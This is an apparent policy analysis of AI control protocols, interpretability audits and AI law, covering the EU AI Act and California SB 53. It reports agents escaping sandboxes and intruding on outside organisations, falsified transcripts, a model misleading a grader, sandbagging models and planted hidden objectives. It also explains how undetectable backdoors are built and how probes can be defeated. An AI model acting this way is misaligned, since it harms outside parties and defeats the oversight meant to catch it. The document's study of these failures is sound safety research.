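Protocols may fail because models are becoming more capable. In July, OpenAI reported that earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. OpenAI's review of a training run behind the Hugging Face incident found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security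 controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

This reading fits OpenAI's incident much better than Anthropic's. Claude reached the internet through an open connection and then used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The classifier gap would have existed regardless of the model's abilities. More recent models may also behave better. In a simulated test with no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

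A model's capability probably affects how much harm a lapse causes more than how often people make one. If someone leaves a connection open, a weaker model might never notice, while a stronger one finds it and uses it to break into a company. As models become more capable, a developer that made the same number of mistakes each year would therefore have more serious incidents. In April, Anthropic said that errors in its own monitoring and security processes reflected a standard of rigour that would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

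The more favourable reading is that people found the failures, limited the damage and made repairs, which is what a protocol with monitoring and incident response is for. Good evidence for this reading has emerged since July. In the July incident, the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came eleven days after the agents regained internet access. In September, a monitor detected the escape within 15 minutes. By October, OpenAI was finding flaws through its own attacks on the system.

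The earlier record is weaker on all three counts. Neither developer's routine monitoring caught any of the five intrusions into outside organisations while they were under way. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its own systems, and Anthropic found the other four only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The Office of Rep. Casar, of the US House of Representatives, objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. OpenAI's repairs in early July held for about a day once testing resumed.

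It is also doubtful that the protocols limited the damage. Activity in the attack on Hugging Face fell after many agents' runs ended on July 12, a week before the alert at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended then. The agents were pursuing a test score, and might have done far more harm if they had been trying to. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode. A control-based argument is supposed to hold whatever the model's aims, but the harm in these cases stayed limited partly because of what the models were aiming for.

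The favourable reading therefore fairly describes how the companies have responded since July, but it does not justify assuming that a protocol rarely fails. If ten developers each had an independent 2% chance of a protocol failure in a given year, the chance of two or more failing in the same year would be less than 2%. OpenAI and Anthropic both had failures in 2026 that harmed outsiders, so 2% looks too low for the protocols they used in the first half of the year. However, these intrusions all happened in tests with reduced safeguards, and none came close to a catastrophe. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure in ExploitGym more than 100 times less likely.

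### Data that would decide between them

Serious incidents are too rare for their count to show soon whether deployment protocols stay in force. If a developer had four one year and eight the next, with the same amount of activity, an increase at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. Regulators would do better to count every lapse, including harmless ones, and divide by the hours that agents worked. They would need separate rates for models of different ability and a consistent method of searching for lapses, since a developer that searches harder will find more.

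The first reading would gain support if lapses per hour rose with capability while scrutiny stayed the same. The second would gain support if developers detected lapses sooner, stopped them faster and saw fewer recur after a repair.

The share of lapses that outsiders find first would also be useful, but a low share could mean either that the developer monitors well or that the victims do not know what has happened to them, as with the two organisations that Anthropic contacted. Companies also choose much of what they disclose, and thezvi took Anthropic's August report as moderately good news only assuming that the company was not silently leaving out the worst.

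A falling lapse rate could also be misleading if models were getting better at hiding what they do. One of the investigators of the July attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". To guard against being misled, a regulator could plant harmless lapses without telling the monitoring staff and record how many the staff find. If the regulator planted 60 and the staff found them all, it could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than one in 20 lapses of that kind. Lapses that a model deliberately concealed would need separate tests, in which a red team does the concealing.

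Statistics would not show why a particular protocol failed or whether the repair was right. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out which safeguards were active during an incident, whether training caused the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents gives it an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and interviews in which employees may share confidential information.

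## Can internal evidence show that a property is present or absent?

Since protocols sometimes fail, a regulator will want to know what a model would do without one. Internal evidence can help, but it is better at showing that a property is present than that it is absent. If an auditor finds a hidden objective and confirms it, that settles the question. If the auditor finds nothing, the strength of the evidence depends on how reliably the method has found such properties before, because a poor method would also have found nothing. Researchers test this by planting a property in a model and asking people or other models to find it without telling them what it is.

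### Searching for a planted objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues described a blind auditing game on a model trained to have a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a program that grades answers during training, in place of human judges. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training worked on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The developers first trained the model on invented documents about a nonexistent Oxford study, which supposedly listed 52 biases that all reward models share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and answers lower if they tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing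 so.

Four teams investigated the model. The three that found the objective had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Seth and Sankarapu present the game as a success for teams with interpretability tools, but the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the tools, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Later experiments suggest that the data mattered more. Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents and let them use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks a model's activations into many simpler features. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents succeeded when the SAE's training data included the documents about the Oxford study and failed when it did not. The SAE may have been mainly an indirect way to search the training data for incriminating passages, so an auditor who can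 choose between the training records and an SAE should probably ask for the records.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found a tool that worked without the data. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One part turns an activation into a short English description, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both parts for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. In a typical successful audit, the agent prompted the model until it showed one of the biases, read the descriptions, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". SAEs trained on the same generic text did not reliably help.

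The test was not quite blind, because the researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never the idea that connected them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

Testing a method on one target also gives little evidence of how often it misses. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

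With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target. Internal tools helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. Steering the target's activations towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%.

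Seth and Sankarapu said they would revise their position if internal evidence proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests. AuditBench suggests that it is no better, but some of the benchmark's hidden behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary conversation, where behavioural tests have the advantage. The agent also used some tools badly, ignoring them, mistaking noise for a signal, or failing to draw the right conclusion from good evidence.

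The same behaviour was much easier to find in some models than in others. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when training documents had described the behaviour. It lost most of its advantage over ordinary chat when the model had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. In a real audit, nobody would know which kind of model they had.

### Models that underperform on purpose

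Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark cannot show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. The UK AI Security Institute tested for such false positives in a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging, and on which tests.

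Two of the five models performed below their ability under certain conditions. Cedar, based on a model with 70 billion parameters, imitated a much weaker 8-billion-parameter model unless its instructions began with a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools was indented by the usual four spaces. The other three did not underperform, but the red team had given two of them odd behaviors and padded the third to make it look larger than it was.

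In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows the probability the team assigned to each model sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had done | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to underperform on many tests | 25% | 96% |
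| Oak | Trained it to underperform on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Nothing harmful; it overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Nothing harmful; it switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Nothing harmful; it is a small model with inflated size | 95% | 95% |

The blue team correctly classified one of five models in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy, but Cedar was sandbagging on many of the tests. Cedar's wrong answers looked just like those of a weaker model, which is the situation in Mahran's theorem.

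Relying on the probes would have worked somewhat better than the blue team's own judgement. They correctly indicated deception in one model across many tests, but they also raised false alarms on models that were not deceptive. Double negatives set the probes off, as the red team had guessed. The blue team could not tell which alarms were false, so it gave the probes little weight.

Training worked best, and a single correct worked example was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so the auditors could remove sandbagging more reliably than detect it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train away any possible underperformance before they measure a dangerous capability. That may be enough for a regulator who only needs to know what a model can do, but it would not reveal why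 the model had underperformed.

Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates from ten models and one blue team. Their password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. The Kane experiments later found that brief training can also expose behaviours already hidden in a model.

### What deception probes can detect

The blue team's probes followed a design that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in February 2025. Goldowsky-Dill's group trained its probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers. The detection rates given earlier, 95–99% at a 1% false-positive rate, come from more realistic scenarios, in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters concealed insider trading or underperformed on safety tests.

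Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered these results promising for monitoring but not good enough for a robust defence against deception. The false-positive rate is one reason for caution, because they measured it on ordinary chats unrelated to deception. Honest conversations about fraud, or ones full of double negatives, may produce more false positives.

Probes have improved since then. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) reports tests of falsehood probes on nine models. In one of the tests, SHADE-Arena, a model tries to carry out hidden sabotage while doing ordinary work. The probes did better than other monitors on two of the three largest models. On Kimi K3, two of the four probe designs had an AUROC of 0.98, but a simpler linear one had 0.89. Given one sabotaged and one innocent case, the simpler probe would rank them in the wrong order 11 times in 100, compared with 2 in 100 for the better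 designs. An auditor therefore needs to know which design suits the model.

The same researchers also tested the probes on political falsehoods, since models developed in China often repeat the Chinese government's position on sensitive questions. These cases are especially useful because the researchers did not introduce the falsehoods.

Researchers still dispute whether one probe can detect every kind of deception. *Rift* (2026) reports that a detector built on Qwen models also worked on two model families that were not used to build it. Activations from different models are not directly comparable, so *Rift* describes each activation by its similarity to the model's activations for a shared set of 48 neutral prompts. The detector also transferred between languages and between different ways of getting a model to deceive.

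*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports more mixed results. It tested whether probes built for 16 types of deception each worked best on their own type. The matching probe ranked among the top three for only 8 of the 16 types. Several types were easy for many probes to detect, which suggests that the probes partly share a general signal of intent to deceive, and the two papers agree on this point. However, both relied on deception that researchers had set up with prompts or synthetic examples, and the second paper leaves open whether its probes would work on agents that plan and use tools.

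### Audits of production models

Anthropic has begun to use tools that examine its models' internals before release. Their clearest successes are in explaining behaviour that someone had already noticed. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that, long before it answered, the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the auditors to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language.

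Internal tools can also provide evidence against a suspicion. In another test, auditors rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which looked like deception. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model wrote its answer, and a separate technique showed that the model had worked out the answer before calling the calculator. The auditors concluded that it had relied on its earlier result and had not planned to mislead anyone.

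In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was instructed not to use a macro, a shortcut in the code, but it used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the NLA descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the added line as a way to mislead the grader. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that internal analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive.

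Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not put into words. They took 50 points from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description at any of them mentioned a test. They counted 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions as aware, and both were about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

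The model's actual belief is not observable, so the researchers checked these figures indirectly, by changing things that ought to affect the belief. When they rewrote test questions to look more realistic, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations they tried. But the tool missed cases. In a blackmail scenario, it found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing. NLA descriptions also often contain false details, so the researchers trust recurring general themes more than single statements.

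None of this evidence shows that a property is absent. If internal evidence from a safety test reveals no unspoken awareness of being tested, the test result becomes more believable. If it reveals some, the regulator knows to discount the result but does not know how the model behaves without that awareness.

### Whether anyone can read a network

Auditors could make a stronger claim about absence if they could list everything in a model and show that a hidden objective was not on the list. Anthropic (2023) argued against starting with neurons, the small units that make up much of a network, because many of them responded to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a vision model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

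The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. A network represents each concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more at nearly right angles. Two directions chosen at random in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 in absolute value, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. A network can therefore store many extra concepts with little interference, provided that only a few are active at once, but a single neuron then takes part in representing many of them.

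Researchers developed SAEs to undo this packing, but Seth and Sankarapu cite studies in which SAEs did worse than linear probes, or no better than random baselines, on practical tasks. In December 2025, Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had shifted from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular safety problems.

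Anthropic kept the larger ambition for longer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had hoped that researchers would understand AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. But on December 3, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also shifted over the past year, towards work likely to help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that recent models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

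By then, several researchers had begun to argue that the original problem was smaller than it had seemed. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that neurons gave as compact an account of a model's computations as SAEs did. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks that he and others misread it.

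Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things began with one idea and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain that pair. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. He describes his new view as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one function.

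*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written at Anthropic, provides some independent support. It examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the name "John" for both a password-cracking program and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and its inputs would seem unrelated to someone who examined only them.

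Goodfire's own technical paper is more cautious than Cammarata's essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, although the comparison was with random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

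Critics doubt how far this extends. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each word or part of a word to keep the rise in error to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks that some of the work will carry over to the leading companies' models but points out that outsiders cannot check because the designs are not public.

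Even if Cammarata is right, an auditor could not yet use the neurons to rule out a hidden objective. A model with a million neurons has two million positive and negative sides to explain, so if 2–4% were unexplained, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 sides. A hidden objective might also consist of ordinary neurons in an unusual arrangement. For example, a neuron that represents "grader" is not by itself evidence of a hidden objective, so an auditor would need to find out whether the model uses it to determine when to behave well.

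Readable neurons would help more with finding hidden behaviours and knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models, although they usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If a developer had used one of those methods and claimed that its model no longer had the knowledge, internal evidence could have exposed the error.

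### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Better tools would not remove every limit. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when an input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant backdoors that no auditor with realistic computing power will find.

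One method can plant a backdoor in any model but hides it only from auditors who cannot see inside the model. The trainer adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature and changes the output if it finds one. An auditor without the secret key could find such an input only by forging a signature. An auditor with access to the weights, however, might notice the added component.

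The other construction works even against an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple networks that start from randomly chosen numbers. The trainer draws those numbers from a slightly altered distribution, and an auditor could detect the change only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

The stronger proof does not cover the large language models that regulators worry about. In 2024, however, Andis Draguns and colleagues built backdoors for transformers, the type of network behind those models. An auditor with full access cannot trigger these backdoors without the key, but might still notice something unusual in the network.

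These results matter mainly for deliberate sabotage. They mean that nobody can certify a finished model as free of planted backdoors from its weights alone. The developer would also need evidence about who had access to the training process and what they did, and Anthropic's claim about engineered misalignment already depends partly on such evidence. The proofs do not show that it would be impossible to find a hidden objective that arose in training, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a cryptographic backdoor by accident.

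A developer can also defeat a probe without cryptography. Earlier work had shown that training a model against internal detectors can defeat them, so Taylor and colleagues barred their red team from doing it. A developer that rewarded its model for low probe scores might defeat the probe unintentionally. An auditor should therefore keep at least one probe out of training and ask how the developer used the others.

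### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a regulator uses a probe as a test of a whole model. Before the test, the regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is deceptive. The probe flags 95% of deceptive models, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Now imagine 10,000 such models, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe misses 5 of the 100 and clears 9,801 of the 9,900 honest models. Of the 9,806 models with a clean result, 5 are deceptive, or about 0.05%. In general, with a prior probability *p*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*:

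P(deceptive, given a clean result) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The table shows that, as with behavioural tests, the value of a clean result depends on how often the method misses. The last column adds 0.002, which the earlier example used as the highest probability of harm from a model that has the desired property.

| Sensitivity | Deceptive models missed, out of 100 | Chance of deception after a clean result | Bound on the probability of harm |
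|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.05% | 0.0025 |
| 80% | 20 | 0.2% | 0.0040 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.5% | 0.0071 |
| 0% | 100 | 1% | 0.0121 |

The probe would flag 99 honest models along with 95 deceptive ones, so only about half of its alarms would be correct.

The false-positive rate is easier to measure than sensitivity, because developers have plenty of responses that they believe to be honest. They have very few models known to have become deceptive without anyone intending it, so they measure sensitivity on models built or prompted to be deceptive. AuditBench suggests that this could be very misleading, because an audit's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The floors in the proposed pilot have the same weakness, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's alignment assessment were also about sensitivity.

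A high detection rate for single responses also does not guarantee a high detection rate for deceptive models. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and an auditor runs it on 1,000 responses from each model. An honest model would set off about 10 alarms. To keep the chance of failing an honest model below 1%, the auditor might fail only models that set off 19 or more. A model that deceived in 100 responses would almost certainly fail, but one that deceived in five would set off about 15 alarms on average and fail only about 12% of the time. A model that never deceived during the test would look like an honest one. Reading every flagged response would help only if the reader could recognise the deception.

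The regulator should also allow for the possibility that the probe does not respond to the real case at all. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and the sensitivity is otherwise 95%. The average sensitivity is then 85.5%, and a clean result leaves a 0.15% chance of deception, about three times the figure in the table. Raising the 95% to 99% would reduce this to 0.11%, while lowering the 10% to 5% instead would reduce it to 0.10%. Running the same probe again would help little, because it would miss the same model for the same reason.

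More planted models would narrow the uncertainty only if they differed in relevant ways. As with the planted lapses, catching all of about 60 independent cases would support a claim of 95% sensitivity, but only for cases of that kind. AuditBench has 56 models, but they share 14 behaviours and four training recipes, so they provide much less evidence than 56 independent cases would.

Deception that nobody planted would make a better test. OpenAI has one candidate in GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it declined to release in September. The company could run existing probes on that model's deceptive and honest responses and publish how many of the deceptive ones they detected. The result would still favour the probes somewhat, because it would cover only deception that ordinary tests had already revealed.

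## What current laws ask developers to show

No current method can prove that a model has no hidden objective, so developers could not comply with a law that required such proof. Seth and Sankarapu believe that lawmakers already make demands of this kind. In their reply to supporters of control protocols, they argue that statutes often require evidence about a property of the model. They cite a provision of the EU's AI Act on interpreting a system's output and the assessments of catastrophic capability under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. If they are right, a developer could not comply just by running its model under a good control protocol.

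The wording of the laws gives them limited support. The main EU text is Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk to things like public health or safety. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how a company can comply. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full California statute.

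The table sorts the laws' main duties, along with the provision on interpreting output in Article 14 of the AI Act. A process duty requires a company to do something, such as write a plan or assess a risk, whatever the result.

| Text | Duty | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Evaluate the model, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing" | Behavioural test |
| Article 55 | "Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | Process |
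| Article 55 | Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Process |
| Article 55 | Ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Protocol |
| Code of Practice | Set criteria for acceptable risk and judge each model by them | Process |
| Code of Practice | Use test methods that minimise deception by the model | Behavioural test |
| Article 14 | Enable overseers to "correctly interpret" a system's output | Model property |
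| SB 53 | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish a risk framework | Process |
| SB 53 | Assess whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" | Process, about a model property |
| SB 53 | Assess and manage risk from internal use, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" | Process, about a protocol |
| SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Process |

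### The EU's rules

Article 14 fits Seth and Sankarapu's reading best. They point out that the AI Act sets no standard of accuracy for the interpretation and provides no way to check it. On a permissive reading, a developer could comply by supplying a map of the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's answer, even if the map revealed little about how the system worked.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is meant to ensure human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It doesn't cover general-purpose models as such, and the EU has postponed it until December 2027 at the earliest. A doctor who sees a patient's risk score, for example, needs to know what the score means and when to distrust it. A developer could largely show that doctors know this by testing them with the software, without having to rule out that the system has a hidden objective.

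Article 55 does not require developers to show that a model lacks a property. But it requires their evaluations to reflect "the state of the art", so if examining a model's internals became standard, the duty would expand to include it without any change to the law. A company could reasonably argue that such methods are not yet standard, given results like those from AuditBench, where the best tool did not use the model's internals.

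Companies sign the Code voluntarily. They can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until a harmonised European standard exists, but following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory writes a framework that defines risk tiers, the safeguards each tier needs, and the criteria for accepting a risk. Before placing a model on the market, it decides whether the model's risks meet those criteria. If they do not, it adds safeguards and reassesses the model.

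This is more demanding than most process duties, since the company has to conclude that the risk is acceptable. It can base that conclusion on evidence about the model, the protocol or both. Signatories to the Code also agree to consider the software around a model and the computing resources it can use when assessing risk.

The Code's rules on testing are the closest it comes to addressing hidden objectives. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains, signatories must use methods that minimise both deception and under-elicitation (failing to bring out everything a model can do). The suggested measures include better prompts, more tools and finetuning. Including finetuning is sensible because it worked well against sandbagging in the UK AI Security Institute's game. Internal evidence could also help by showing whether a model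 had recognised a test. However, minimising deception during a test falls well short of showing that a model is not deceptive.

A signatory reviews its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a model develops "materially changed capabilities and/or propensities". The review must list any departures from the framework and the reasons for them. A regulator could use that list to estimate how often a protocol fails, but only from lapses the company had noticed. A lapse as long as Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap could begin and end between two annual reviews.

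AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that companies need only publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but still calls this a significant improvement on current practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, receives the full framework.

Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Companies establish similarity partly by comparing benchmark scores, so a new model with a hidden objective might qualify as similarly safe if it scored much like its predecessor.

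### California and New York

SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model evading control, serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or help with weapons of mass destruction.

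Seth and Sankarapu are partly right about SB 53, because a dangerous capability is a property of the model. But the law only requires a company to assess its model's capabilities and publish a summary of the results. A company could comply by reporting that its model had a dangerous capability, and could still release the model as long as it followed its own framework.

SB 53's provision on internal use addresses the same danger as a control-based safety case, which is that a model gets around the measures meant to contain it. But the law sets no minimum for monitoring coverage or response time, so an inspector could check only the conditions the company sets for itself. The company sends a confidential summary of its internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. According to an analysis prepared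 for the California Legislature, amendments removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements.

Because companies must "comply with" their own frameworks, the law has more force than its many process duties suggest. If a company promised in its framework that a monitor would read all internal agent activity, leaving some of it unmonitored would be a violation. The company in effect writes its own protocol, which the state can enforce, so it has a reason to promise little. It can weaken a promise later if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

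A claim about a model's properties can become enforceable in a similar way. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might break this rule by announcing, without good evidence, that its model had no hidden objective, but it would not break the rule by saying nothing about hidden objectives.

A company must report a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get past controls or monitoring, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This is the only kind of reportable incident that does not require actual harm, such as death or injury.

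It is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under these definitions. The harm was far from catastrophic, so a duty to report would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that met the test. They falsified parts of some transcripts, but only on a small scale. The exception for evaluations might not apply, because ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking, not deception. A law intended to bring such incidents to the state's attention should make it clearer whether developers have to report them.

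Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In California's model, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. To the extent that New York's RAISE Act follows this model, its duties also fall mainly under process.

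### The survey of 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu base their broader claim on a survey of 21 governance instruments. Some are binding laws. Others, such as Canada's code and Australia's safety standard, are voluntary, and one, California's SB 1047, is a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

For each instrument, they estimated how much access a checker would need to confirm the evidence the instrument accepts. Their scale has five levels: a model's outputs, supporting documents, partial access to internals, full access to weights and training, and access by state bodies with legal powers. They then compared this with the access that outside evaluators routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, and the difference is the audit gap.

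Green means there is no gap, amber means better access arrangements could close the gap, and red means closing it would take access not yet in wide use. Sixteen instruments are amber and three are red. Singapore's framework is partly green, and a UN resolution has no rating.

The ratings do not follow from the definition. Seth and Sankarapu list nine instruments as needing access only to outputs, which evaluators already have. All nine should therefore be green, but eight are amber and the ninth, Singapore's, is only partly green. They also list Article 55 and SB 53 as both needing access to outputs and documents, yet rate Article 55 amber and SB 53 red. A diagram in the same paper places SB 53 at a deeper level of access than the table does.

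Seth and Sankarapu begin their explanation of SB 53's red rating with the duties to publish a transparency report and disclose incidents. They then assume that a meaningful report depends on the developer being able to characterise certain properties of its model, such as the absence of warning signs of loss of control. By the end, they include the absence of hidden objectives among the claims "the statute requires", though the statute contains no such requirement. The red rating therefore describes how hard it would be to verify a claim that they think the law needs in order to work.

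Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a forbidden false statement and failing to follow the company's own framework. In the same explanation, Seth and Sankarapu mistakenly write that the law has "no civil-penalty apparatus", which they attribute to legislators dropping SB 1047's penalties.

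Legislators kept the penalty but cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the legislative analysis. The law's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, which Seth and Sankarapu could fairly have called weak.

California's SB 53 requires no outside audit. An earlier version would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The enacted law instead requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties and report how far they were involved. The audits in the earlier version would only have checked whether companies followed their own safety protocols, and would not have tested for hidden objectives.

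The mistake about penalties does not change the rating, which concerns verification, not enforcement. But it does affect how far to trust the rest of the survey, because SB 53 was one of only four rows that Seth and Sankarapu checked against primary texts. The others were Article 55, Singapore's AI Verify and China's interim measures on generative AI. They relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the remaining 17 rows. They also tested whether their overall finding would hold under different ratings, but that analysis refers to four red rows when the table has three, apparently because it counts SB 1047 twice.

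Seth and Sankarapu's survey is more convincing on a narrower point, the difference between what a developer must file to comply and what an outsider could confirm. A developer can comply with SB 53 even if nobody outside the company can check its assessment. METR came close to this position in February, when it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because it had evidence from elsewhere.

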